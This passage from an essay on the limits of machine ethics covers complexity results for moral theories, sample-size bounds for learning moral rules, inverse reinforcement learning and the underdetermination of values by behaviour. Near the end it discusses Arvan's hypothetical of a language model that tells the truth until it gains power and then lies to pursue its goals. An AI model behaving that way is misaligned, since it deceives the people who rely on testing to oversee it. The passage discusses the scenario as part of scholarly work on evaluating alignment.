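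Nearly all targets of that size are arbitrary collections of behaviours with nothing in common. A hospital has no use for these, so a method for finding ethical behaviour can fail on every one of them without any loss. Those failures would matter if the hospital's problem were picked at random from all the targets. The theorems threaten machine ethics only if ethics has no structure that a method could use.

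The no-free-lunch theorems don't establish whether the search space for machine ethics has any structure. A strict particularist, who thinks no pattern unites right acts, should worry about the theorems more than a generalist should. Even if the space has structure, the search method has to suit it. The problem of the two robots in the corridor is simple, but a search that changes one robot at a time won't solve it.

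Gyges cites later proofs that the no-free-lunch results stop holding when simpler problems are more likely, with a program of *n* bits given a weight of 2^−*n*. Whether a search does better than random generation again depends on the choice of measure. Someone who expects ethics to have a long description can accept the proofs but doubt that they help much.

### Plans, laws and worst cases

Even a problem with plenty of structure can take far too long to solve. If a robot has ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10^20 possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, and one more step would multiply that time by ten.

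A computer may not have to check every possible sequence of actions. Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps and can be in any of 1,000 states, and that what it should do next depends only on its current state. The computer can find the best action for every state at the last step, use those results to find the best actions at the step before, and continue back to the start. This takes 10 × 1,000 × 20 calculations, or 200,000. The shortcut becomes less useful if history matters morally. If the robot makes a promise at step 2 that it must keep at step 19, its states have to include a record of its promises, and the number of states can grow very fast.

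*Computational complexity theory* studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, usually in the worst case. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method always solves it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of its size. The class *NP* contains yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in that class. *NP-hard* problems are at least as hard, but need not be yes-or-no problems. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all problems in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

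Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz applied these ideas in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). They defined a *social law* as one that forbids every robot in a group from taking certain actions in certain states. A law is *useful* if each robot can still get between the states that matter to it, whatever the others do within the law. A law can fail by being so loose that robots obstruct one another or so strict that they can't do their jobs. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general.

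They also found good laws by hand. In one example, robots on a grid keep moving along a single fixed loop that passes through every square. The robots never collide, and each can reach any square, in at most 99 moves on a ten-by-ten grid. The NP-completeness result means that no fast method is likely to work for every group of robots in every environment. But a hospital only needs a law for its own corridors, which may be one of the easy cases.

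### How hard is it to follow a moral theory?

Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, classified decision problems drawn from consequentialism, deontology (duty-based ethics) and virtue ethics. Virtue ethics concerns character, which he treats mainly as something an agent learns. Some of the problems in his table are *PSPACE-complete*, which means they are at least as hard as anything in NP and probably harder, and some are *undecidable*, which means no program can answer every case correctly.

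| Tradition | Problem | Assumptions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Choose the best single action | An oracle gives the moral value of every action | Work grows in proportion to the number of actions |
| Consequentialism | Choose the best combination of actions | The same oracle, but actions can change one another's value | Work doubles with each extra action |
| Consequentialism | Calculate the probability of an outcome | The network of causes can have any shape | NP-hard, even approximately |
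| Consequentialism | Plan with a partial view of the world | The relevant probabilities are known | PSPACE-complete for a limited period, undecidable for an unlimited one |
| Deontology | Look up the rule for a situation | The machine recognises the situation and has the right rule | One step |
| Deontology | Apply the Golden Rule to other people's preferences | The machine knows how every action affects every preference | Actions × preferences × people |
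| Deontology | Find the most beneficial rules that nobody gains by breaking | Everyone's options and payoffs are known | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Virtue ethics | Learn a trait from examples | The trait belongs to a known class of patterns | Tractable for some classes, NP-hard for others |

The easy rows depend on generous assumptions. A deontological machine can act in one step because the table assumes someone has already found the right rules and worked out how to recognise when they apply. The first two rows assume an oracle that does all the work of predicting consequences, but choosing a combination of actions is still hard. Ten actions give 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 if their order matters. Twenty actions give about a million combinations, or about 6.6 × 10^18 if order matters.

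A machine could have a complete and fairly short description of moral value and still be unable to find the best combination of actions. Suppose there are 200 possible actions, and they affect one another's value only in pairs. Then 20,100 numbers, one for each action and one for each pair, are enough to calculate the value of any combination. But there are about 10^60 combinations, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general.

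Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true. The conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect". He concentrates on exact solutions, partly because accepting anything less would require deciding how close to the best is close enough. For the same reason, he sets aside the objection that morality requires only permissible actions.

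A permissible action need not approximate the best one. A robot that must avoid one forbidden action out of four can stop searching as soon as it finds any of the other three. Much of the difficulty in the consequentialist rows comes from having to rule out every better alternative, which a standard made of constraints and permissions doesn't require.

The evidence for this distinction is mixed. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that Reynolds found in 2005 that evaluating actions could take exponential time under both consequentialism and deontology. Lindner and colleagues found in 2020 that checking a plan against certain deontological principles takes time proportional to the plan's length, whereas the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. The two analyses set up the problem differently, so neither settles how hard deontology is in general.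 Lindner and colleagues also found that principles of harm avoidance were harder to check than simple prohibitions, which suggests that constraints become harder to check once they require predictions.

Worst-case proofs are also easy to apply too broadly. Van Rooij and co-authors claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. Their argument is about worst cases, since the proof allows any distribution of situations and responses, though Gyges calls it another counting argument. Gyges still has a good answer to the broad conclusion in the example of a phone's autocorrect, which chooses well from an enormous number of possible words and phrases without checking them all, because people don't type arbitrary strings.

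### Saving the answers

A machine that meets the same problem repeatedly can do the hard work once. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a small simulated world with ten ethical situations, each offering several actions. They gave every action a random moral value between −40 and +40, which the machine could learn only by trying it. They then ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted the steps:

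- One consequentialist algorithm tried every action in a situation and from then on compared all the results before choosing the best.
- Another took the first action it found with a positive value.
- A hybrid tried everything, as the first did, but then saved the best action as a rule for that situation.

The algorithm that accepted a positive value was much faster than the one that compared every option, but it made worse choices. The hybrid reached the same values as the full comparison with about a twentieth of the computation. All three had mostly stabilized after about 100 decisions.

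The saving depends on the same ten situations recurring. If every situation were new, the hybrid could never use a rule. The experiment also lets the machine discover that an action is terrible by doing it, but Stenseke and Balkenius say that exhaustive exploration makes sense only when no action is devastating. Their result is most relevant to machines with a narrow, repetitive job, whose designers can explore in advance.

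A saved rule can also stay in use after the reasons for it no longer hold. Stenseke calls people's trust in inherited rules "optimistic conservatism", since a rule may have lasted because it works or because nobody compared it with the alternatives. Checking the alternatives takes some of the work that the rule was supposed to save.

### The drone that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes a stronger claim than Stenseke, based on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong.

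Passamonti applies this to machines that learn moral principles from data and then reason with them. In his version, a moral question is whether an action has some moral property and is consistent with all the machine's earlier commitments. His example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets (especially aircraft), minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has locked on to an enemy base when civilians appear beside the target. The drone must reconsider, and if its calculation never ends, it will carry on and strike without having decided to.

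Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will always reach a decision. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, so he concludes such machines can't be moral agents, though he grants that many of their decisions may be computable.

The theorem says that no single checker can determine for every program whether it will stop, but it doesn't prevent engineers from choosing a program they know will stop. They could give the drone two seconds to reconsider and have it abort the mission if it hasn't finished. The program would then always halt, even if the moral calculation was still running. In Passamonti's example, the strike goes ahead because the designers made striking the default, and they could have made aborting the default instead.

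A timer guarantees a decision but not a good one. Aborting could also be wrong, for instance if the aircraft are about to bomb a city. A timer also doesn't settle whether anyone can prove that a finished machine will behave well.

People would also find Passamonti's standard difficult to meet. He says a human operator in doubt would always decide or pass the decision to a senior officer, but he gives no argument for this. People sometimes freeze, or are still deliberating when the moment to act has passed. If moral agents must be guaranteed to reach a decision in every possible case, it isn't clear that any exist.

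### Good enough for people

The same reply applies to most of the complexity results. If finding the best combination of actions takes longer than the age of the universe, no human has ever done it either, at least in the hard cases. People get by with *heuristics*, quick methods such as keeping promises and asking before borrowing things, which work well enough in the situations they usually meet. Stenseke accepts this and proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action shouldn't demand calculations that its followers can't carry out.

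Limited computing power can even make cooperation easier. If two perfectly rational players know exactly how many rounds of Axelrod's game they will play, both defect in the last round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Stenseke cites a result by the economist Abraham Neyman that players with too little memory to count the rounds can sustain cooperation, because they can't carry out that reasoning.

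Appealing to heuristics rebuts the claim that machines can't be ethical because they can't calculate the best action, but it doesn't show that a given machine has good heuristics. "Keep your promises" is quick to apply because people worked out over a long time which promises to make, when to release one another from them and what to do when they conflict. A randomly chosen rule could be just as quick to apply but would usually be much worse, so a programmer who relies on heuristics still has to find good ones or a way for the machine to learn them.

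## How many examples does a learner need?

A programmer who can't write down good heuristics can have a machine learn from cases that people have already judged. The machine may need fewer examples than the number of possible rules suggests, because a single example can eliminate a large share of the wrong rules.

Take a learner with a fixed set of candidate rules, or *hypotheses*, one of which is correct. It sees cases drawn at random, each with the right verdict, and picks any hypothesis that agrees with all of them. The danger is that it picks a bad one, meaning a hypothesis that gives the wrong verdict in more than a share ε of cases. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random case with a probability below 1 − ε, and with *m* independent cases with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If the set contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most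 |H| × e^(−ε*m*). To keep that chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here *m* is the number of examples, ε the tolerated error rate, |H| the number of hypotheses, δ the tolerated risk of an unlucky sample, and ln the natural logarithm. Computer scientists call this kind of learning *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Probably" corresponds to δ and "approximately" to ε.

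Suppose we want 99 per cent confidence of an error rate no higher than 1 per cent, so ε and δ are both 0.01. If the right rule takes 100 bits to describe, there are about 10^30 hypotheses, and about 7,400 examples are enough. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 69 examples.

The hospital robot is a much worse case if its forbidden actions follow no pattern, because there are then 4^1000 hypotheses.

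| Hypotheses | Situations the robot can meet | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| All 100-bit rules | any number | about 7,400 |
| All possible tables | 1,000 | about 139,000 |
| All possible tables | 1,000,000 | about 139 million |

The smaller table has only 1,000 entries, so the engineers would do better to ask for the answers and type them in. They wouldn't need the 7,400 examples either. Learning a short rule becomes worthwhile when there are far more situations than examples.

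The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner may need far fewer. A robot that memorised random cases from the smaller table and guessed the rest would reduce its average error to 1 per cent after about 4,300 examples. That is more than four times the number of cases in the table, because random draws repeat some cases.

A learner that considers every table equally likely has no inductive bias, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it. Considering only 100-bit rules is a very strong bias. A weaker bias allows rules of any length but gives shorter ones a higher prior. If the correct rule has prior probability *P*, then ln(1/*P*) replaces ln|H| in the formula, and the number of examples needed depends on the length of the correct rule instead of the size of the set. With a prior of 2^−13,500, a learner would need about 936,000 examples to learn the moral code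 whose features interact in threes, fewer than the 1.7 million that Delphi's makers had.

### What the formula assumes

That comparison is too favorable to Delphi, because the formula assumes that every verdict is correct and that one hypothesis fits them all. People disagree about moral cases, and the right rule may not be among the hypotheses. The learner can then aim only for an error rate within ε of the best available hypothesis, and the standard guarantee becomes (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ). For 100-bit rules, this raises the number of examples from 7,400 to about 1.5 million. With 1.7 million examples, a learner could handle rules of about 24,500 bits under the first formula but only about 115 bits under the second.

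The guarantee also holds only if the machine's later cases come from the same distribution as its examples. A robot that learned from daytime cases, for instance, has no guarantee at night. Even when the distributions match, the formula doesn't account for how serious the errors are, which is also the weakness of a rule that allows 100 lapses anywhere. Engineers could compensate by collecting a separate set of examples for grave situations, if they know which situations those are.

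The formula doesn't include the computation needed to find a rule that fits. A computer that tested a billion 100-bit rules a second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all. Faster methods exist for some kinds of rule, but Stenseke's survey includes others that are NP-hard to learn.

### Four cases out of eighteen

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built a system that learned from a handful of cases. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), they start from Ross's view that several duties can outweigh one another. Ross didn't say how to weigh these duties, so they try to have a machine learn how. In their dilemma, a patient refuses a treatment, and the doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

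Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 on each of three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and promoting the patient's welfare. In one case, a patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons and risks fairly mild complications. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy and −1 on each of the other duties. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −1 on autonomy and +1 on each of the others. According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

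This scheme produces 18 cases. The Andersons gave the program the right answers to four, and from these it learned a principle that also gave the right answers to the other 14. The principle was that a doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgments.

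With two options in each case, there are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to answer all 18. Four answers still leave 16,384 possibilities, so the examples alone can't explain the program's success. The scores explain much of it. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit would produce 18 cases. If we assume that more harm, more lost benefit or less autonomy never weakens the reason to challenge a refusal, only 175 of the 262,144 ways remain. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 of those, so the program must also have relied on its preference for certain kinds of rule.

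The PAC formula would give 163 examples for 175 hypotheses, even with a 5 per cent error rate and 95 per cent confidence. That is nine times the number of cases that exist, which shows how much the formula can overestimate the examples needed when a problem is small and the learner's bias suits it. But the experiment is also a small test, because people had already decided which duties mattered and turned each refusal into numbers. The program didn't learn how to judge whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so someone still has to do that.

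Critics of machine ethics worry about cases unlike those a machine has learned from. In 2018, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins objected that machines making their own moral decisions could behave unpredictably in new situations. The Andersons have long argued that an explicit principle lets a machine handle situations its makers didn't foresee, and lets people ask it for a justification. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they add that such a machine should work in a particular domain, with a principle drawn from cases where the right action is clear. The Andersons would not let it act on its own where ethicists disagree.

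This is a good reply for the medical program, since anyone can print its answers to all 18 cases. It is less convincing for a robot on a ward, because the principle's answer can be predicted only after something has scored the situation. If two cases get the same scores but ethicists judge them differently, the Andersons would add a duty or a finer scale, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

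Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so they are even less predictable. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes settling for "broad predictability", which means that answers may vary as long as they are morally acceptable. This suits a permissive standard like the hospital robot's. But there is no printable list of answers to check, so people have to test the model instead. If a finished machine passes 461 random tests without a fault, people can be 99 per cent confident that it fails in no more than 1 per cent of cases. That is far fewer than the 7,400 examples needed to choose among 100-bit rules, but the tests must still resemble the situations the machine will meet.

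### How people learn moral rules

Children don't get 7,400 labelled cases for each moral rule. The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks they manage without them because they are born with a moral grammar, much as Noam Chomsky argued that they are born with knowledge of what human languages can be like. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They judge quickly, often can't explain the difference, and were probably never taught it. Mikhail suggests that the mind automatically breaks an action into its goal, means and side effects, then applies rules such as a ban on intentional battery and a principle that treats harm as a side effect more leniently than harm as a means.

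On this account, the set of hypotheses is small before the child hears any examples. Shaun Nichols, whose work with Gaus showed how people fill the gaps in a moral code, thinks that ordinary statistical reasoning can explain more of the child's learning. His learner is *Bayesian*, which means it starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and raises the probability of those that made the evidence more likely.

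Suppose a child has to work out whether a rule forbids only making a mess or also forbids leaving someone else's mess uncleaned. Suppose also that, under the broader rule, half of the violations people mention would involve leaving a mess. If the first three violations the child hears about all involve making one, that was certain under the narrower rule but had only a one in eight chance under the broader rule. After ten such examples, the evidence favours the narrower rule by 1,024 to one, so the child can infer that leaving a mess is allowed without being told. Psychologists call this the *size principle*, because the evidence favours the smallest hypothesis that fits.

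In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols and colleagues showed adults a few violations of an unfamiliar rule. When every violator had caused the forbidden result, participants tended to conclude that the rule didn't apply to someone who merely let it continue. When the examples included someone who had let it continue, they tended to conclude that the rule covered both. The researchers also looked at records of adults talking to young children and found that the prohibitions were overwhelmingly about what the child does.

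The experiment shows that people can learn a fine moral distinction from very little evidence, without anyone stating it. It can't show that children acquire their morality this way, because the participants were adults who already knew many rules. Nichols's learner also needs the ideas of doing and allowing before it can compare the two hypotheses, and Mikhail could reply that such ideas are part of the grammar. If Nichols is right, engineers might need to add little that is specific to morality to a general learner with human concepts, whereas if Mikhail is right, someone must supply the grammar or the machine must recover it from human behaviour.

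### When several answers are right

The size principle works if the examples are a fair sample of what a rule covers, but a teacher's examples may not be. A nurse showing the robot what to do might always call a member of staff, even when waiting would be equally acceptable. The robot would then see only one permissible action and learn nothing directly about the others.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that a standard method can fail badly in this position. Suppose there are two hypotheses about which answers to a question are acceptable. One lists 100 answers and the other lists 101, and they share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is equally likely to give any answer on the correct list will prefer the shorter list, because it gives the shared answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. If the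 longer list is correct and the learner picks at random from the shorter one, it will be right 1 per cent of the time, however many demonstrations it sees, whereas a learner that copied the demonstrator would always be right.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* gives a different learning method that does nearly as well as the demonstrator. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses about which answers are correct, so having several right answers needn't make learning hopelessly slow.

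In ordinary problems with one right answer per case, a set of hypotheses that is learnable when it contains a perfect one is also learnable when it doesn't, in the weaker sense that the learner can come close to the best available. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that this can fail when a learner is given demonstrations and a case can have several right answers. This is a problem for ethics, where few people would claim that their list of hypotheses includes a perfect one.

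Demonstrators make mistakes too. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that without feedback on its answers, a learner that gives one response can need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, where ε is the error. If it can give two or more responses and is judged only on the best one, the number is proportional to 1/ε. At an error of 1 per cent, those factors are 10,000 and 100. An adviser that offers a nurse two suggestions could benefit if the nurse can recognise the better one, but a robot that has to act by itself gets only one response.

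### Do human values pass through a bottleneck?

A machine could learn what a person is trying to achieve instead of learning a rule for each situation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had a machine watch an expert and try to do as well. They assumed the reward behind the expert's behaviour is a weighted sum of *k* known features, such as hitting another car or driving in the right-hand lane. The machine measures how much of each feature the expert's behaviour produces, then looks for a policy that produces about the same amounts. If the amounts match, the total reward matches too, whatever the weights are.

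In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for the program to imitate each of five driving styles. It learned to avoid collisions from a careful driver and to hit as many cars as possible from a driver who did that, so fast learning is not evidence that the learned behavior is good.

A recent online essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, uses Abbeel and Ng's mathematics to argue that machines can learn human values only if those values pass through a few dimensions. It suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, and that the inconsistency of human values may be a sign of this compression. The calculation rests on a formula for how many demonstrations, or *trajectories*, are enough:

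*m* ≥ 2*k*/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k*/δ).

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards matter, with a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The error ε is now the tolerated shortfall in total reward, and δ is again the risk of failure. The essay sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05.

| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

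The essay concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed", but that a bottleneck would cut that number by a factor of about 200. Its author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

The numbers don't support that conclusion, because Abbeel and Ng proved only that they are enough, while the essay treats them as necessary. One of Abbeel and Ng's own experiments used 64 features and a horizon of about 100 steps. With the essay's settings, the formula gives about a billion trajectories for that experiment, but the program came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. It needed even fewer when told which features mattered, which supports the essay's claim that fewer dimensions help.

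The essay also wrongly describes an ε of 0.1 as a 10 per cent tolerance. In the formula, ε is an absolute amount of total reward, which can reach 100 when γ is 0.99, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of 1 per cent of the maximum. A tolerance of 10 per cent of the maximum would reduce the number of trajectories from 21 billion to about 2.1 million.

The gap between simple and complex values also mostly disappears. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) proved a guarantee in which the number of trajectories grows only with the logarithm of *k*, the number of features, and they believe the same holds for Abbeel and Ng's method. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of trajectories by about 1.8 instead of 177. With the 10 per cent tolerance and no other sources of error, their formula gives about 11,000 trajectories for 10 features and 19,000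 for 1,000.

Syed and Schapire also show that a little moral knowledge can help an apprentice do better than its expert. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice copies the expert's balance of features, so its performance stays close to the expert's even when the expert does badly. Syed and Schapire's apprentice can sometimes improve on the expert, for example by having fewer collisions, if the programmers say in advance which features are good and which are bad.

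All of these results assume that the learner already knows the features, and finding them may be the hardest part of learning ethics. The essay cites research on language models in which four components reproduced nearly all the effect of training on human preferences. One commenter replied that a model may also represent elephants with a single direction, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number is useful only to a system that already knows what an elephant is.

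Another objection is that neither a small genome nor simple inborn rewards limit what experience adds to a person's values. The essay proposes a test that could help, in which people make many pairwise choices about values and researchers see when further choices stop improving predictions of the next one. If the choices vary along about ten dimensions, predictions should stop improving after roughly 150 choices, by the essay's estimate. That result would suggest that people's choices vary along few dimensions, though each dimension could still take a long time to describe.

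## Can observed conduct single out the right values?

Abbeel and Ng's program was trained on demonstrations by a simulated driver who hit as many cars as possible, and it learned to do the same. In the simulator that was correct, because the driver was aiming at the cars. On a real road, someone who keeps hitting cars is probably drunk or bad at driving, but the program would still copy the collisions, even after another thousand hours of demonstrations.

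Inferring values from conduct is a case of *underdetermination*, in which several incompatible hypotheses fit all the evidence. The problem arises in machine ethics both when a machine has to infer values from what people do and when people testing a machine have to infer what it will do from what it has done so far.

### From choices to values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a *reward function*, which scores every action in every state, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) gives "do what humans would find most rewarding" as a goal that calls for this method. The machine would have to work out what people find rewarding from their behaviour, including what they say about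 themselves.

Petersen also repeats an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a letter sealed in an envelope. The machine would have little reason to harm anyone while it was still guessing, since the letter probably forbids harm. But it can't open the envelope, so it needs observed conduct to be a good guide to those values.

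Researchers have long known that many reward functions fit the same choices. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If a nurse always picks tea over coffee, rewards of 2 and 1 explain her choice as well as rewards of 20 and 10, and a robot would bring her tea either way. Other ambiguities matter but go away with more observation. A nurse who always takes the stairs may like exercise or dislike the lift, and her behaviour in a building with an escalator might show which.

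*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes. It splits a person into a reward function for what the person values and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. Any combination of the two that produces the person's actual behaviour is a possible interpretation of them.

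Suppose the hospital robot watches a nurse who smokes a cigarette every afternoon.

| Reading | What she values | How she chooses | How a robot could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Smoking | She picks what she values most | Bring cigarettes |
| Anti-rational | Anything but smoking | She picks what she values least | Hide the cigarettes |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She does the same thing whatever the rewards | It can't |
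| Her friends' reading | Her health, and to some extent smoking | She plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | Help her to quit |

All four readings predict that the nurse smokes the same cigarette at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the nurse's actual behaviour is compatible with any values she could have.

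Asking the nurse what she wants doesn't solve this problem, because her answer is also behaviour. On the anti-rational reading, she says the opposite of what would serve her values. The theorem holds even if the observer knows in advance what she would do and say in every possible situation. No amount of behaviour eliminates any of the wrong values, so the formula for how many examples a learner needs doesn't apply.

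A machine that knew nothing more could do very little for her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how far a machine's total reward falls short of the best it could have earned. Whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. For example, a machine that always picks the same one of two options might always pick the worse one. Tossing a coin limits its expected regret to half the maximum, but no strategy guarantees less.

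### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right reading

Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, and the no-free-lunch theorems no longer apply once simpler problems are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity does not solve the problem of inferring values from conduct. Their argument, which measures simplicity by description length, runs roughly as follows.

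1. Any reading reproduces the nurse's behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Someone who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into the rational reading with a few extra lines. They give a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. The anti-rational and indifferent readings are just as easy to build.
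3. So these three readings are among the simplest possible.
4. A sensible reading is longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

Suppose her behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe, the rational reading 10,050 and her friends' reading 10,400. A learner that gives a description of *n* bits a prior of 2^−*n* would favour the rational reading over her friends' by about 10^105 to one.

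Even if the learner could restrict itself to readings as subtle as her friends', it would still have to rule out the mirror image of their reading. This reverses all her values and also reverses the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two changes cancel out, so both readings predict the same behaviour, and the reversed one takes only a few more bits to describe. If the difference were 5 bits, the same prior would favour the original by 32 to one, but a difference that small depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number in a list and none for finding the largest, a planner that picks the worst option might be the shorter one.

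The final step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Their best evidence is that a sensible interpretation of someone's conduct needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include facts like these. Judgments of what is irrational also vary between cultures and between people in the same culture, and one person's judgments may change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have searched for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without success. This argument is about as weak as the same argument against short ethical theories.

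The construction also works on physics. Physicists split the history of the world into laws and starting conditions. Somebody could instead treat the whole history as one enormous law that ignores the starting conditions, and by the same reasoning this would be among the simplest descriptions. That might seem to count against the construction, since simplicity is useful in physics. But physicists mostly want predictions, and all the competing splits predict the same history. A robot also has to decide whether to bring the cigarettes, and even a perfect prediction of what the nurse will do doesn't settle that.

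Evidence from her brain might help, since the theorem covers only behaviour. Her brain might contain a process that works like a craving and none that works to choose the worst option. But somebody would still have to decide which brain processes count as values. Petersen lists this as an unsolved problem in value learning, even for computers, whose workings engineers can inspect completely.

### What the remedies cost

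The usual remedy is to assume something about how people err. Under *noisy rationality*, people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so they usually choose well but sometimes slip at random. This is a reasonable model of someone who occasionally presses the wrong button. But if the nurse smokes on nine days out of ten, the model implies that smoking is worth 2.2 units more to her than not smoking, since *e*^2.2 is about 9. Another year of the same behavior only strengthens this conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, so their mistakes don't average out.

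Owain Evans and colleagues instead model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer a person's preferences at the same time. If the nurse signs up every morning for a course to stop smoking and smokes every afternoon, such a model could infer that she values her health but discounts the future steeply. This seems right, but it assumes that her morning behaviour reflects what she values. Someone else could say that she enjoys smoking and signs up for courses because her colleagues nag her. The machine needs an assumption about which behaviour expresses her values before it can learn how strong her bias is.

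Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and compare the need for them to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A wrong assumption can be worse than none, because a machine with a mistaken model of people may make disastrous decisions with high confidence. Whoever writes the assumption also decides which of a person's choices to overrule.

People still manage to understand one another, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They don't think the result is a reason for despair, since there are many options between assuming that people are nearly rational and assuming only that the truth is simple. A single sentence ruling out anti-rational nurses would do more than a lifetime of watching nurses, but a person has to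 supply it, or the machine has to pick it up from what people have written about one another.

### The liar who hasn't lied yet

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a related argument about judging machines by their conduct in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article that summarises a paper he published in the journal *AI & Society*. He argues that aligning a language model with human values is impossible. His reasoning comes to this:

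1. People can put a language model in an unlimited number of situations, so the number of functions it could have learned is effectively infinite.
2. Researchers can test only a tiny part of these situations. No safety test has shown what a model does with real power over humanity, because no model has had it.
3. For every aligned function that fits the test results, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well and differ only later.
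4. So no evidence can show that a model has learned the aligned function, and at any given time it is far more likely to have learned a misaligned one.

Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the machine gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lies to achieve its goals. Both fit everything observed before that date. The date has passed, but a later one would work just as well. He also doesn't think that studying a model's internal workings helps, because it only gives researchers more observations from a limited set of conditions.

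The example descends from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something *grue* if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" exactly as well as "all emeralds are grue", but the two predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

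"Grue" looks like a trick to us because its definition mentions a date, but "green" would look just as suspicious to people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours. They would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*, which means that people are entitled to extend "green" to new cases because they have long used it in predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue" that way. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, thinks this solution has had surprisingly little attention. Entrenchment only partly helps an engineer, since the habits of human speakers don't guarantee that a neural network has learned the same concepts.

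### Do more functions make it more probable?

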